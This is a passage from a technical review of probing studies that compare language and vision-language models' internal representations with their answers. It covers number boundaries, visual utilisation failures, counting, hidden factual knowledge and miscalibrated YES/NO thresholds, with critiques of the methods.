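The boosted formula did better in all six models, at every layer included in the main comparison, but it raised the average correlation by only 0.02 to 0.09. The boundary is clearer in a simpler measure, as the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. Around 100, where Cacioli used numbers from 70 to 130, the boosted formula raised the correlation by 0.16 to 0.48.

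To check that the boosted formula wasn't just picking up general unevenness, Cacioli tried it with false boundaries. At 15, the continuous formula did better in every model. At 150, the boosted formula did slightly better, by 0.01 to 0.04. Cacioli suggests this could be leakage from the boundary at 100, although every number in that test was between 130 and 170. The false boundary at 150 had far less effect than the real one at 100, but in some models it had nearly as much as the one at 10. The evidence for a boundary at 100 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for one at 10, which depends more on the control at 15 and the distances between neighbours.

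### Can the models name the boundary?

Cacioli also asked the models to classify each number by choosing between options labelled A and B, such as "one digit" and "two digits". The base version of Llama 3 couldn't do the task because it had no training in following instructions. Only two of the other five models switched answers near 10.

| Model | Rise in correlation at 10 | Rise in correlation at 100 | Answers to "one digit" or "two digits" |
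|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | Switch at 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | Switch at 11 or 12 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | Change gradually but never cross 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | About 50% throughout |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | About 50% throughout |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.032 | 0.305 | Not testable |

Cacioli concludes that Llama, Mistral and Phi represent the category without being able to report it. But Mistral had an extreme preference for one answer letter, whichever option it labelled. Cacioli tried to cancel out this bias by swapping the options and averaging the two probabilities, which can also cancel out information about the category in the model's answers.

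For example, suppose a model favours option A by 8 logits. Seeing 12 adds 2 logits to "two digits", and seeing 7 subtracts 2. For 12, the probability of "two digits" is about 99.995% when that option is A and 0.25% when it is B, an average of 50.1%. For 7, the average is 49.9%. The model separates the two numbers clearly, but the average probabilities are almost the same. If Cacioli averaged the logit differences instead, the bias would cancel, leaving +2 for 12 and −2 for 7.

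*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) found this problem in a test of models' values. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same letter in both orders for all 18 dilemmas, which made it look almost perfectly neutral. When the researchers accessed it in a way that let it reason first, it did this for only 22% of them. A score near 50% can therefore come from the way a researcher asks the question.

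Phi may have had trouble with the A/B format too. It also performed at chance when asked which of two numbers was larger, which suggests that its problem went beyond not knowing how many digits a number has. Llama's answers did change with the number, so some of the information reached its output. A bias towards one option could have kept its answers from crossing 50%.

The two successful models weren't entirely reliable either. Gemma's boundary moved by more than two numbers when Cacioli changed the wording, although one version asked whether a number was "small" or "large", and the answer to that doesn't have to change at 10. Qwen's boundary was more stable but slightly too high. The experiment shows that two models can name the boundary at least roughly, but leaves open whether the other three can. A better test would ask how many digits a number has and let the model write the answer.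 "One digit" and "two digits" are ordinary phrases, so a missing word is unlikely to explain any of these failures.

### Does the boundary affect the answers?

Four of the models chose the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, so Cacioli couldn't test whether they were more accurate across the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers. But in five of the six models, the logits for the two answers were further apart when the pair crossed that boundary, even after he matched the pairs for distance. The boundary, or whatever causes it, seems to affect the output.

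To test for a causal effect, Cacioli found the direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations that best separated numbers below 10 from the rest. He then pushed the activations along this direction and measured the model's confidence about which number was larger, using the difference between the logits, which is normally about 8. A push at layer 5 changed this difference by 0.621, and a push at layer 8 changed it by 0.242 in the opposite direction. A push at layer 16, where the boundary is much clearer, changed it by only 0.018.

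Cacioli concludes that the model uses the category in early layers, and that the clear boundary in later layers has little effect on its answers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), he found a similar pattern for the size of numbers. Pushing activations along a direction for size had 4.1 times the effect of a random push in early layers, but only 1.2 times in later ones.

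The difference between 0.621 and 0.018 probably exaggerates the contrast. Cacioli scaled each push by the size of the probe's weights, and a probe generally needs smaller weights where the two groups are further apart, so the later pushes may have been weaker. Random pushes of the same size also had less effect in later layers. The category push had about 70 times their effect at layer 5, 11 times at layer 16 and 34 times at layer 23, so its effect weakens less sharply and less steadily than the raw figures suggest.

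Cacioli tried this on only one model and measured its confidence about which number was larger, not its ability to name the category. To test naming, a researcher could shift the activations for 9 towards those for two-digit numbers and ask the model how many digits the number has.

### Where the boundary comes from

Cacioli tested whether models have a boundary between "cold" and "hot", using temperatures from −20°C to 100°C and an assumed boundary at about 22°C. The continuous formula did better in all six models. This suggests that having a common word for each end of a scale isn't enough to create a boundary inside a model, but people don't switch from "cold" to "hot" at an exact temperature either. The range also includes negative numbers and changes in the number of digits, which could hide a weak effect. Cacioli notes that a sharper distinction, such as singular and plural, would be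 a better test.

The format of the input is a more likely explanation for the boundary at 10. Language models receive text as tokens, and four of the six models split 10 into one more token than 9. But Llama 3 uses a single token for each number, and both of its versions still have the boundary. Cacioli infers that an extra character is enough to produce it. However, Llama receives only the token's identity, not the number of characters in it, so it must have learned from its training text that 10 differs from 9 in some way.

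Models learn about the spelling of numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, each of which was a single token. Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Adding *edit distance* (the number of characters to change, add or remove to turn one number into the other) raised this to 73%.

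Edit distance could also explain the boundaries. Turning 8 into 9 or 10 into 11 takes one edit, but turning 9 into 10 takes two and turning 99 into 100 takes three. A model that combines numerical distance with edit distance would have a jump at 10 and a larger one at 100, even if it had no category of two-digit numbers.

Learning a category can create a boundary too. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) models how learning to categorise things can move the categories apart inside a neural network and draw the members of each category together. Two clusters of activations may therefore reflect a learned category, the spelling of the input or the way the model splits text into tokens, so the clusters alone don't show that the model has a concept it can't put into words.

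A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating Cacioli's experiment with numbers written as words, such as "nine" and "ten", which keeps the meaning but removes the digits. If the jump disappeared, the digits would be the likely cause. If it remained, the model would probably have learned something about the quantity ten itself.

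## Vision-language models: comparing internal features with answers

In the slant experiment, a probe recovered the angle of a surface from visual tokens although the model answered badly. Other researchers use the same design with more ordinary image tasks, solving each task once by reading the model's visual features and once by asking the model. If only the features give the right answer, the information reached the model and the error arose later.

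An early example is *Vision language models are blind* (2024), which introduced BlindTest, a set of very simple tasks. VLMs often answered incorrectly when asked whether two circles overlapped, though they did almost perfectly when the shapes were much farther apart. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the features of small open models, both at the vision encoder and after the layer that converts its output into visual tokens. The features at both points contained enough information to solve the tasks, so the information seemed to be lost inside the language model.

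### Six tasks with and without the language model

Fu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They attached each of four vision encoders to the same language model, Vicuna. They froze the encoders during training, so the VLM received exactly the features that the direct readout used.

The depth task is to tell which of two objects is closer to the camera. Three other tasks use a marked point in one image and four candidate points in another. The correct candidate is the same spot in the same scene (low-level matching), the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence) or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The last two tasks are to match a painting to another in the same style and to find the image that shows a different object from the rest.

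The readout was a similarity test that needed no training, except in the depth task, where it included a trained component. The table averages the results over the four encoders.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | VLM's answers | VLM's answers with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25% | 68% | 22% | 24% |
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 43% | 28% | 31% |
| Object affordance | 25% | 33% | 16% | 16% |
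| Depth | 50% | 86% | 64% | 61% |
| Art style | 50% | 73% | 51% | 44% |
| Different object | 25–33% | 54% | 32% | 31% |

The models did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. A better encoder didn't help either. The encoder DINOv2 gave the best readout in five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it wasn't the best at any of them.

Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. One was that the language model's layers gradually destroy the visual information. The team repeated the readout at every layer, and its accuracy mostly held up, although it fell sharply at the last layer in a few cases. Another was that the models misunderstood the prompts. To test this, the team added up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and adjusted them on 1,000 examples, which helped only slightly.

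The remaining explanation was that the language model uses the information poorly. The researchers trained the encoder, the conversion layer and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Training the language model helped most, but the gains were small on the task of finding the different object. In the matching tasks, the trained language model also attended more to the marked points.

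This is good evidence that the fault lies in the language model, but it may not be entirely a failure to use visual information. The models strongly favoured certain answer letters, and training the language model reduced that preference. Like a misplaced threshold, a preference for one letter can hide a correct ranking of the options. The trainable prompt vectors could probably have corrected such a simple bias, but they barely helped. Still, the comparison would be more convincing if the team had corrected the letter scores before measuring the gap.

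### How many errors have the answer inside them?

Fu and colleagues showed that a gap exists on average. Veikherman and colleagues asked what share of a model's individual errors this gap explains. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Each question listed the possible answers, such as eleven basic colours, so the model only had to choose one.

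They divide errors into two kinds. In a *representation failure*, the model's visual representations lack the evidence needed for the right answer. In a *utilisation failure*, the representations contain the evidence but the model doesn't use it successfully. They want to find μ, the share of errors that are utilisation failures.

Their probe, VELens, builds on the logit lens. Suppose the object is a red traffic light:

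1. At every layer, the researchers use the lens to rank the whole vocabulary for each visual token in the part of the image that shows the traffic light.
2. They calculate the share of the other colour words that rank below "red". If "red" beats nine of the ten alternatives, the score is 0.9.
3. They average this score over the traffic light's visual tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. A simple classifier, trained on labelled objects, combines these numbers and decides whether the evidence for "red" is present.

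Another probe checks whether the model has located the object. Together, the two probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An imperfect probe gives an imperfect estimate of μ, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculate bounds. They run the probe again on two altered versions of each image. In one, noise covers the object. In the other, a blur covers everything else, which makes the object stand out. Let D be the share of errors in which the probe detects the evidence in the original image, D₋ the share with noise and D₊ the share with the blurred background. Then:

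1 − (1 − D) / (1 − D₋) ≤ μ ≤ D / D₊

In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors. The probe detects the evidence in 80 of them, in 40 after the noise and in 90 after the blur. The lower bound is 1 − 20/60, or about 67%, and the upper bound is 80/90, or about 89%.

The lower bound assumes that the probe is at least as likely to detect nothing when the evidence is missing as when noise covers the object. In the example, it detects nothing in 60% of the noisy images, so it should detect nothing in at least 60% of the errors with missing evidence. It detected nothing in only 20 of the original images, so at most 20/0.6, or about 33, of the errors can lack the evidence. At least 67 are therefore utilisation failures. The upper bound relies on the matching assumption about evidence that is present.

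The estimates of μ for the real models were 84.4% (LLaVA) and 70.0% (Qwen), with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The upper bound is less useful because blurring the background barely changed the probe's detection rate.

### What the bounds depend on

The published figures for LLaVA imply that the probe still detected the evidence in about 31% of the noisy images. The lower bound is therefore valid if the probe falsely detects evidence in no more than about 31% of the errors where the evidence is missing. That seems plausible, since the attribute probe was right 81% to 91% of the time on LLaVA's development data. But the errors may come from unusually difficult images, and nobody can check the assumption directly without knowing which errors lack the evidence.

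A bigger problem is that the probe doesn't compare the right answer with the one the model gave. Suppose the right answer is "red", but a visual token ranks "green" first and "red" second. "Red" still ranks above nine of the ten alternatives, so the probe may count this as evidence for red. If the model then answers "green", the method may record a utilisation failure, although the model followed the stronger signal. Some of the estimated utilisation failures could therefore be cases where the representation was ambiguous.

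The labels also complicate the comparison, because Veikherman and colleagues merged 61 colour labels into eleven. Teal became "blue", beige became "white" and off-white became "gray". A model that calls a teal chair "green" is marked wrong only because it draws the line between blue and green in a different place. The shape labels are even rougher, since "triangular" also covers diamonds and octagons.

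The researchers then tried to correct the errors by increasing the model's attention to the object. *Attention* lets one token take in information from others. They multiplied the weight that the question's tokens gave to the object's visual tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected the evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made almost 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

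The difference between 25.2% and 12% supports the diagnosis, because directing attention to an object should help more when the model has encoded the answer. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object is evidently only part of the problem. *Seeing but Not Believing* traced attention through the layers of several VLM families and found that deeper layers often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong.

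### Counts that the model gets wrong

Counting is a cleaner test than colour because the boundary between three and four objects is objective. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tested four small VLMs on images of one to nine objects. They trained probes on activations from the last token of the prompt, some to predict the true count and others to predict the model's answer.

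Most kinds of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 80%. The models answered correctly between 24% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the type of image. Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's answer. The two sets of probes also relied on different directions in the activations, which suggests that the model's answer doesn't simply follow the signal that best predicts the true count.

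A probe could do well here without finding anything like a number. The synthetic images show separate objects of a fixed size on a white background, so more objects cover more of the picture, and the probe could rely partly on the covered area, which is a simpler cue.

To test for a causal effect, El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the activations of the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, along the directions their probe had learned. Accuracy on the most varied images rose from about 27% to 46%, whereas random pushes didn't help. But they used the correct answer to choose each push. If the model answered "five" and the correct answer was "three", they pushed the activations from "five" towards "three". The experiment shows that these directions can change the answer, but not that the model had the right count, because a push towards "three" might work just as well on a picture of seven objects.

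In their other repair, which doesn't use the correct answer, a probe predicts whether the model's answer is wrong. When it predicts an error, the researchers tell the model that it was wrong and ask again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by 15.6 points in the best case, for InternVL2-4B. In that case, asking again about every image worked equally well, so the probe mainly saved computation.

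Learning that one answer is wrong also makes guessing easier, since only eight of the nine counts remain. InternVL2-1B was wrong on 73.5% of the most varied images. Guessing at random among the other eight counts would have gained it about 9 points, but it gained only 5.3. In Qwen3-VL-8B's best result, the second attempt raised accuracy from 67% to 77%, a gain equal to nearly a third of its errors and well above the one in eight expected from guessing.

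Other studies find the count inside models that report it inaccurately. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes of a Qwen3-VL model decoded the count with more than 99% accuracy at the vision encoder and through the first 40 layers of the language model. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) used 10,800 synthetic images designed to separate number from other properties. Number information appeared early in the vision encoders, and the differences between models arose mainly in the language model. These results are correlational, but they make it unlikely that poor visual encoding explains most counting errors on simple images.

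*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision encoders captured little about how objects are arranged, which lowered performance on spatial questions. It also found that the drop in accuracy from visual features to text answers varies greatly between models. On photographs of everyday objects, probes of the visual features scored 97% to 98% for three VLMs, but the text answers scored 38% for BLIP-2, 70% for InstructBLIP and 90% for LLaVA-1.5. The LLaVA-1.5 result shows that turning pictures into words does not have to cause a large drop.

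### A fairer comparison, and a repair

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang returned to matching tasks and corrected two weaknesses of the earlier comparisons. The main probe reads only the position from which the model produces its answer, so it doesn't benefit from marked locations. Zhang also *calibrated* the model's answers by fitting a simple correction to the scores for the letters A to D. If the gap exists merely because the model favours one letter, calibration should remove most of it.

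The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would give 25%. The last column is a readout of the visual tokens at the marked locations. In the squiggle task, the matching shapes are exact copies. The photographs show either the same scene twice or two different objects of the same kind.

| Task | Answers | Calibrated answers | Probe at the answer position | Readout of visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
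| Squiggles | 41% | 43% | 64% | 100% |
| Same scene | 77% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| Same kind of object | 44% | 46% | 43% | 60% |

Calibration changed little, so letter preferences don't explain these errors. The information seems to get lost at different points. With squiggles, the result of the comparison reaches the answer position, but the model doesn't use it. With two objects of the same kind, the visual tokens contain enough information for a better answer, but that information never reaches the answer position.

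Zhang tested whether the signal for squiggles affects the answer by removing or amplifying it. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. To check whether changes at that layer could affect answers at all, Zhang also pushed the model towards a letter it hadn't chosen. That switched 3% to 4% of the answers, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the layer has only a small influence on answers.

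The gap between the model's answers and the probe was almost the same for squiggles as for shapes with familiar names. When the shapes had familiar names, Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the marked shape, and it always found the right letter when given a shape's name. Doing these two steps in turn would give the right answer about 82% of the time, but the model answered only 63% of the questions correctly, so it often failed to combine them.

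A language model's attention is divided among many parallel units called *heads*, and a small group of them compares the second image with the first. Zhang trained only these heads, which contain 0.02% of the model's parameters, and accuracy on the photographs of similar objects rose by 25 to 28 points. The training changed which tokens the heads attend to, not what information they pass on. The improvement is therefore strong evidence that the visual tokens already contained much of what the model needed, and that the model could learn to use it without a new vocabulary.

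### Recognising a thing and knowing about it

Some questions, such as which country a building is in, require knowledge as well as perception. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) divided errors on such questions using the model's behaviour instead of a probe. They first removed any question that one of their four VLMs could answer when shown a blank white image.

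They then ask the model whether the picture shows the building, using its correct name, and repeat the question with the names of three other buildings. The model passes if it answers "yes" to the correct name and "no" to the rest. If it passes but got the original question wrong, they ask that question again with the building's name included. If the model now answers correctly, they classify the error as an *unrecallable fact*, because the model could recall the fact when given the name but not from the picture alone. If it still answers incorrectly, they classify the error as an *unknown fact*.

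An unrecallable fact closely resembles a utilisation failure. The model can confirm what the picture shows and can answer correctly when given the name, but it doesn't connect the two. The yes/no test may miss some of these cases, because a model that tends to answer "yes" will accept a wrong name and fail, even if its logits favour the right one. Vo and colleagues would then record an *unknown entity*, although the fault was a misplaced threshold for answering "yes".

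They also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answers, and used the predictions to choose a remedy. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. However, the remedies include naming the object and supplying relevant facts, so much of the gain may come from new information rather than better use of what the model had encoded.

### Simple visual questions at the frontier

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the best current models are much better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right four times in a row on closely related questions. Occasional, unrelated errors would produce most of that drop, since a model that is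 right 97% of the time would get four in a row right about 89% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several models got these wrong, although the answers are simply "four" and a list of common colours.

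Models have more room to improve on harder tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities, and GPT-6 Astra has the best score in 11 of them. Before its results were available, eight other models had all failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions in all three attempts. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which requires looking repeatedly at different parts of an image, people scored 96.1% and GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 10.6%.

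These tests show that the newest models still make visual errors, but not whether the errors are representation or utilisation failures. Telling these apart requires the model's activations, which companies generally don't release for their best models. The results from small models may not apply to larger ones. Even among the open models that Zhang tested, the gap for exact copies was smaller in the version with 32 billion parameters than in the one with 8 billion, and the larger version almost always matched named shapes correctly.

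### Errors that a missing word can't explain

A coarse vocabulary can't explain why a model calls a red traffic light "green", because the model has both words. In Veikherman and colleagues' experiment, the question contained the word "red". VELens also measures the rank of the word itself, and when it detects evidence for "red", that word already ranks above most other colours in the visual tokens. A coarse vocabulary also can't explain why a model answers "five" when its activations indicate three, since it has both of those words too.

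This argument covers a large share of the gaps that researchers have measured, partly because of how they choose their questions. They usually need a label to mark an answer right or wrong, and the easiest labels to use are common words. They rarely ask about differences that have no name, so their tests can't show how often models leave such differences out of their answers.

The merged colour labels are a good example. Suppose a model's activations clearly separate a teal chair from a navy one, but it answers "blue" for both. The test would mark both answers as correct, even though the model shows the same split between fine perception and coarse vocabulary as the simulated agents.

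Matching tasks don't require names for the items because the model answers with a letter. Shahgir and colleagues argue that models still rely on names to find the match. But Zhang found that the gap between what the model represents and what it answers is the same for squiggles as for familiar shapes, which suggests that names raise accuracy without narrowing the gap.

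## Text models: hidden knowledge or a misplaced decision threshold

Text-only language models can also give a wrong answer while their activations hold evidence for the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this for factual questions. They define a model as having *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its activations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more accurately than any score based on its output probabilities.

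### Ranking a thousand answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the official answer if the model hadn't produced it. Another language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

They then scored every answer in several ways. One *external* score is the probability that the model writes the answer. Another is the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe of the model's activations for the question and answer together. The quality of each score is

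K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

For example, one question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 was most likely to write "BMW", and its probabilities of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in only three pairs, so K was 0.375. The "True" score ranked the correct answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

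Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. This is a relative gap, so if the external score had a K of 0.5, the probe's would be 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap. K depends only on how the scores rank the answers to each question, so adding the same amount to every score would leave K unchanged. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a 46.5% chance of being correct, and gave every other answer less than 10%, but a threshold of 50% would have rejected all six.

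### A model that always answers YES

The threshold matters much more in the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to 1,200 logic questions in a row. Each question lists some premises and asks whether a conclusion follows from them. The researchers used 30 forms of argument on 20 topics each, and paired every valid conclusion with an invalid one that differs by a single edit. Some edits negate the conclusion, while others swap two nouns, for example changing "the application builds successfully" to "the module builds successfully".

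Half the conclusions were valid, so the model's accuracy was exactly 50%. Reordering the options didn't change any of its answers. The model can write "NO", since it did so 40 times when the researchers negated the question.

A probe trained on 29 forms of argument and tested on the remaining one had an AUC of 0.964. The model's *margin*, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. Most of the distinction was therefore still present in the model's output logits and was lost only when the model gave a YES or NO answer.

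### How one number hides the distinction

The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the decision threshold of zero. The d′ between valid and invalid items, based on the spread within each group, was 1.72.

We can estimate the effect on the answers by assuming that the margins in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread. In units of the standard deviation of all the margins together, the valid items average about 5.3 and the invalid ones about 3.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.76 within each group. An invalid item would get a NO only if it fell more than five within-group standard deviations below its group's average, which would happen about once in ten million items. We would therefore expect no NO answers among the 600 invalid items.

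Now suppose the threshold moves from zero to 4.6, halfway between the two groups. The accuracy should then be

Φ(d′ / 2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 0.81

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues found almost exactly this. They fitted a single threshold on 29 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%, and the fitted threshold was always close to 2.93 logits.

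The correction doesn't need labelled examples. Because half of the items were valid, the researchers could set the threshold at the median margin, which also gave 81.0%. Outside an experiment, though, people rarely know what share of the answers should be YES.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have moved the threshold without teaching the model much logic. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered raised accuracy to 90%. No threshold on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the model probably did some of the logical inference in its written reasoning.

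The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues compared 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93). A threshold fitted to one wording worked well for wordings with a similar offset, but gave only 63% to 75% accuracy when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. The threshold therefore has to be estimated again when the question is asked in a different way.

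The model's tendency to answer YES probably didn't come from training it to be agreeable, because the base version, which had no such training, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES to almost everything. The version with 4 billion parameters did not have this problem and was right 93% of the time. The version with 8 billion was right only 85% of the time, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO.

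Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When the researchers asked the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one option order. The model separated the cases almost perfectly but reversed the labels, which no change of threshold can fix. This failure is the closest in the study to a vocabulary problem, because "A" and "B" have no established meaning in logic.

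### Three diagnoses and a maze

To diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues propose measuring both the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a probe.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misalignment | Near 0.5 | High | A method that reads or changes the activations |
| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

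In *misalignment*, the activations separate the cases, but along a direction that the output head doesn't use. Villuri and colleagues also call this "concealment", although neither measurement tests for a motive. *Absence* means only that a linear probe finds little, since the model could represent the distinction in a more complicated way. A model can also show a mixture of these problems. Qwen3-0.6B's errors in logic were mostly miscalibration, with a small amount of misalignment, indicated by a probe AUC 0.076 higher than the margin's.

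The logic questions are an imperfect test of reasoning because a false conclusion may sound implausible even without the premises. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, and it reached 0.933 on negated conclusions. Its AUC was only 0.592 when the false conclusion used the same words in different roles. Restoring the premises raised that to 0.915, so the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises to some extent.

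The maze control removes the clue entirely. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to say whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false positions look alike. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

The small model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. Both are close to the chance level of 0.5, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge. This shows that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge every time a model fails.

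For paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Misalignment was the larger problem here, since most of what the probe detected was missing from the margin. By the same calculation as before, a better threshold would raise accuracy only to about 56%. The threshold account is therefore much stronger for the logic questions than for the maze. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, a new threshold raised maze accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

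### What the visible answer gives away

In these experiments, a model judges a conclusion someone else wrote. Many claims about hidden knowledge come from generation, where the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tested generation, with a baseline that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

The baseline predicted correctness about as well as the probe when simple keyword matching decided which answers were correct (AUC 0.870 vs. 0.856). When two strong language models graded the answers strictly, the baseline did much better than the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 vs. 0.818). The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the errors were visible in the text. Even before the model had written anything, features of the question, such as the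 number of premises, predicted success better than any probe.

This is a serious objection to studies that lack such a baseline, but it only partly applies to the study by Gekhman and colleagues. They compared answers to the same question, so a probe couldn't gain anything by recognising difficult questions. Their answers were short names, which leave less room for differences in length or completeness. They also compared the probe with the model's own output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, but they showed this for judging logical conclusions, not for recalling facts.

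The wording of the answers could still have helped the probe in *Inside-Out*. The correct answers in its training data matched the official ones word for word, while the incorrect ones were more random samples from the model. The probe might have partly learned what an official answer looks like, which would have helped it recognise the official answers that the researchers added to the test. A baseline trained on the answers without the questions would show how much this matters.

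Some facts may also seem hidden because the question doesn't prompt the model to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as *known* if the model can answer all four questions about it, two of which reverse the direction. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

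GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's activations.

Their definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowing, however. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. With an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Still, the failures were concentrated among rare facts and reversed questions, so chance can't account for all of them.

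### When changing the threshold doesn't help

A single threshold works only if the same bias affects every item. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found an error that this correction does not fix. They used 80 questions that contradict common sense, for example by describing a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with up to 72 billion parameters, a probe was at least 97% accurate at identifying the answer that the description supported, while the models' yes/no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

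Recalibrating the output scores didn't fix the answers, probably because the common-sense answer is "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, so a single shift can't correct for both. Changing the answer format made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 99% of the time when choosing between two lettered options that stated opposite directions of causation. The model could evidently express the distinction, and it also had the words "yes" and "no".

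The probe's score is weaker evidence than it looks. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly confounded with question format, and probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% on others. The comparison of answer formats is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

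A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random labels. The linear probe's success is better evidence about ELMo because the probe was less able to memorise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, much as a faulty analysis of brain scans once seemed to find signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

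A model may represent information that has no effect on its answers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense was useless for the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, roughly as often as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, and accuracy fell to just over 60% when these were random.

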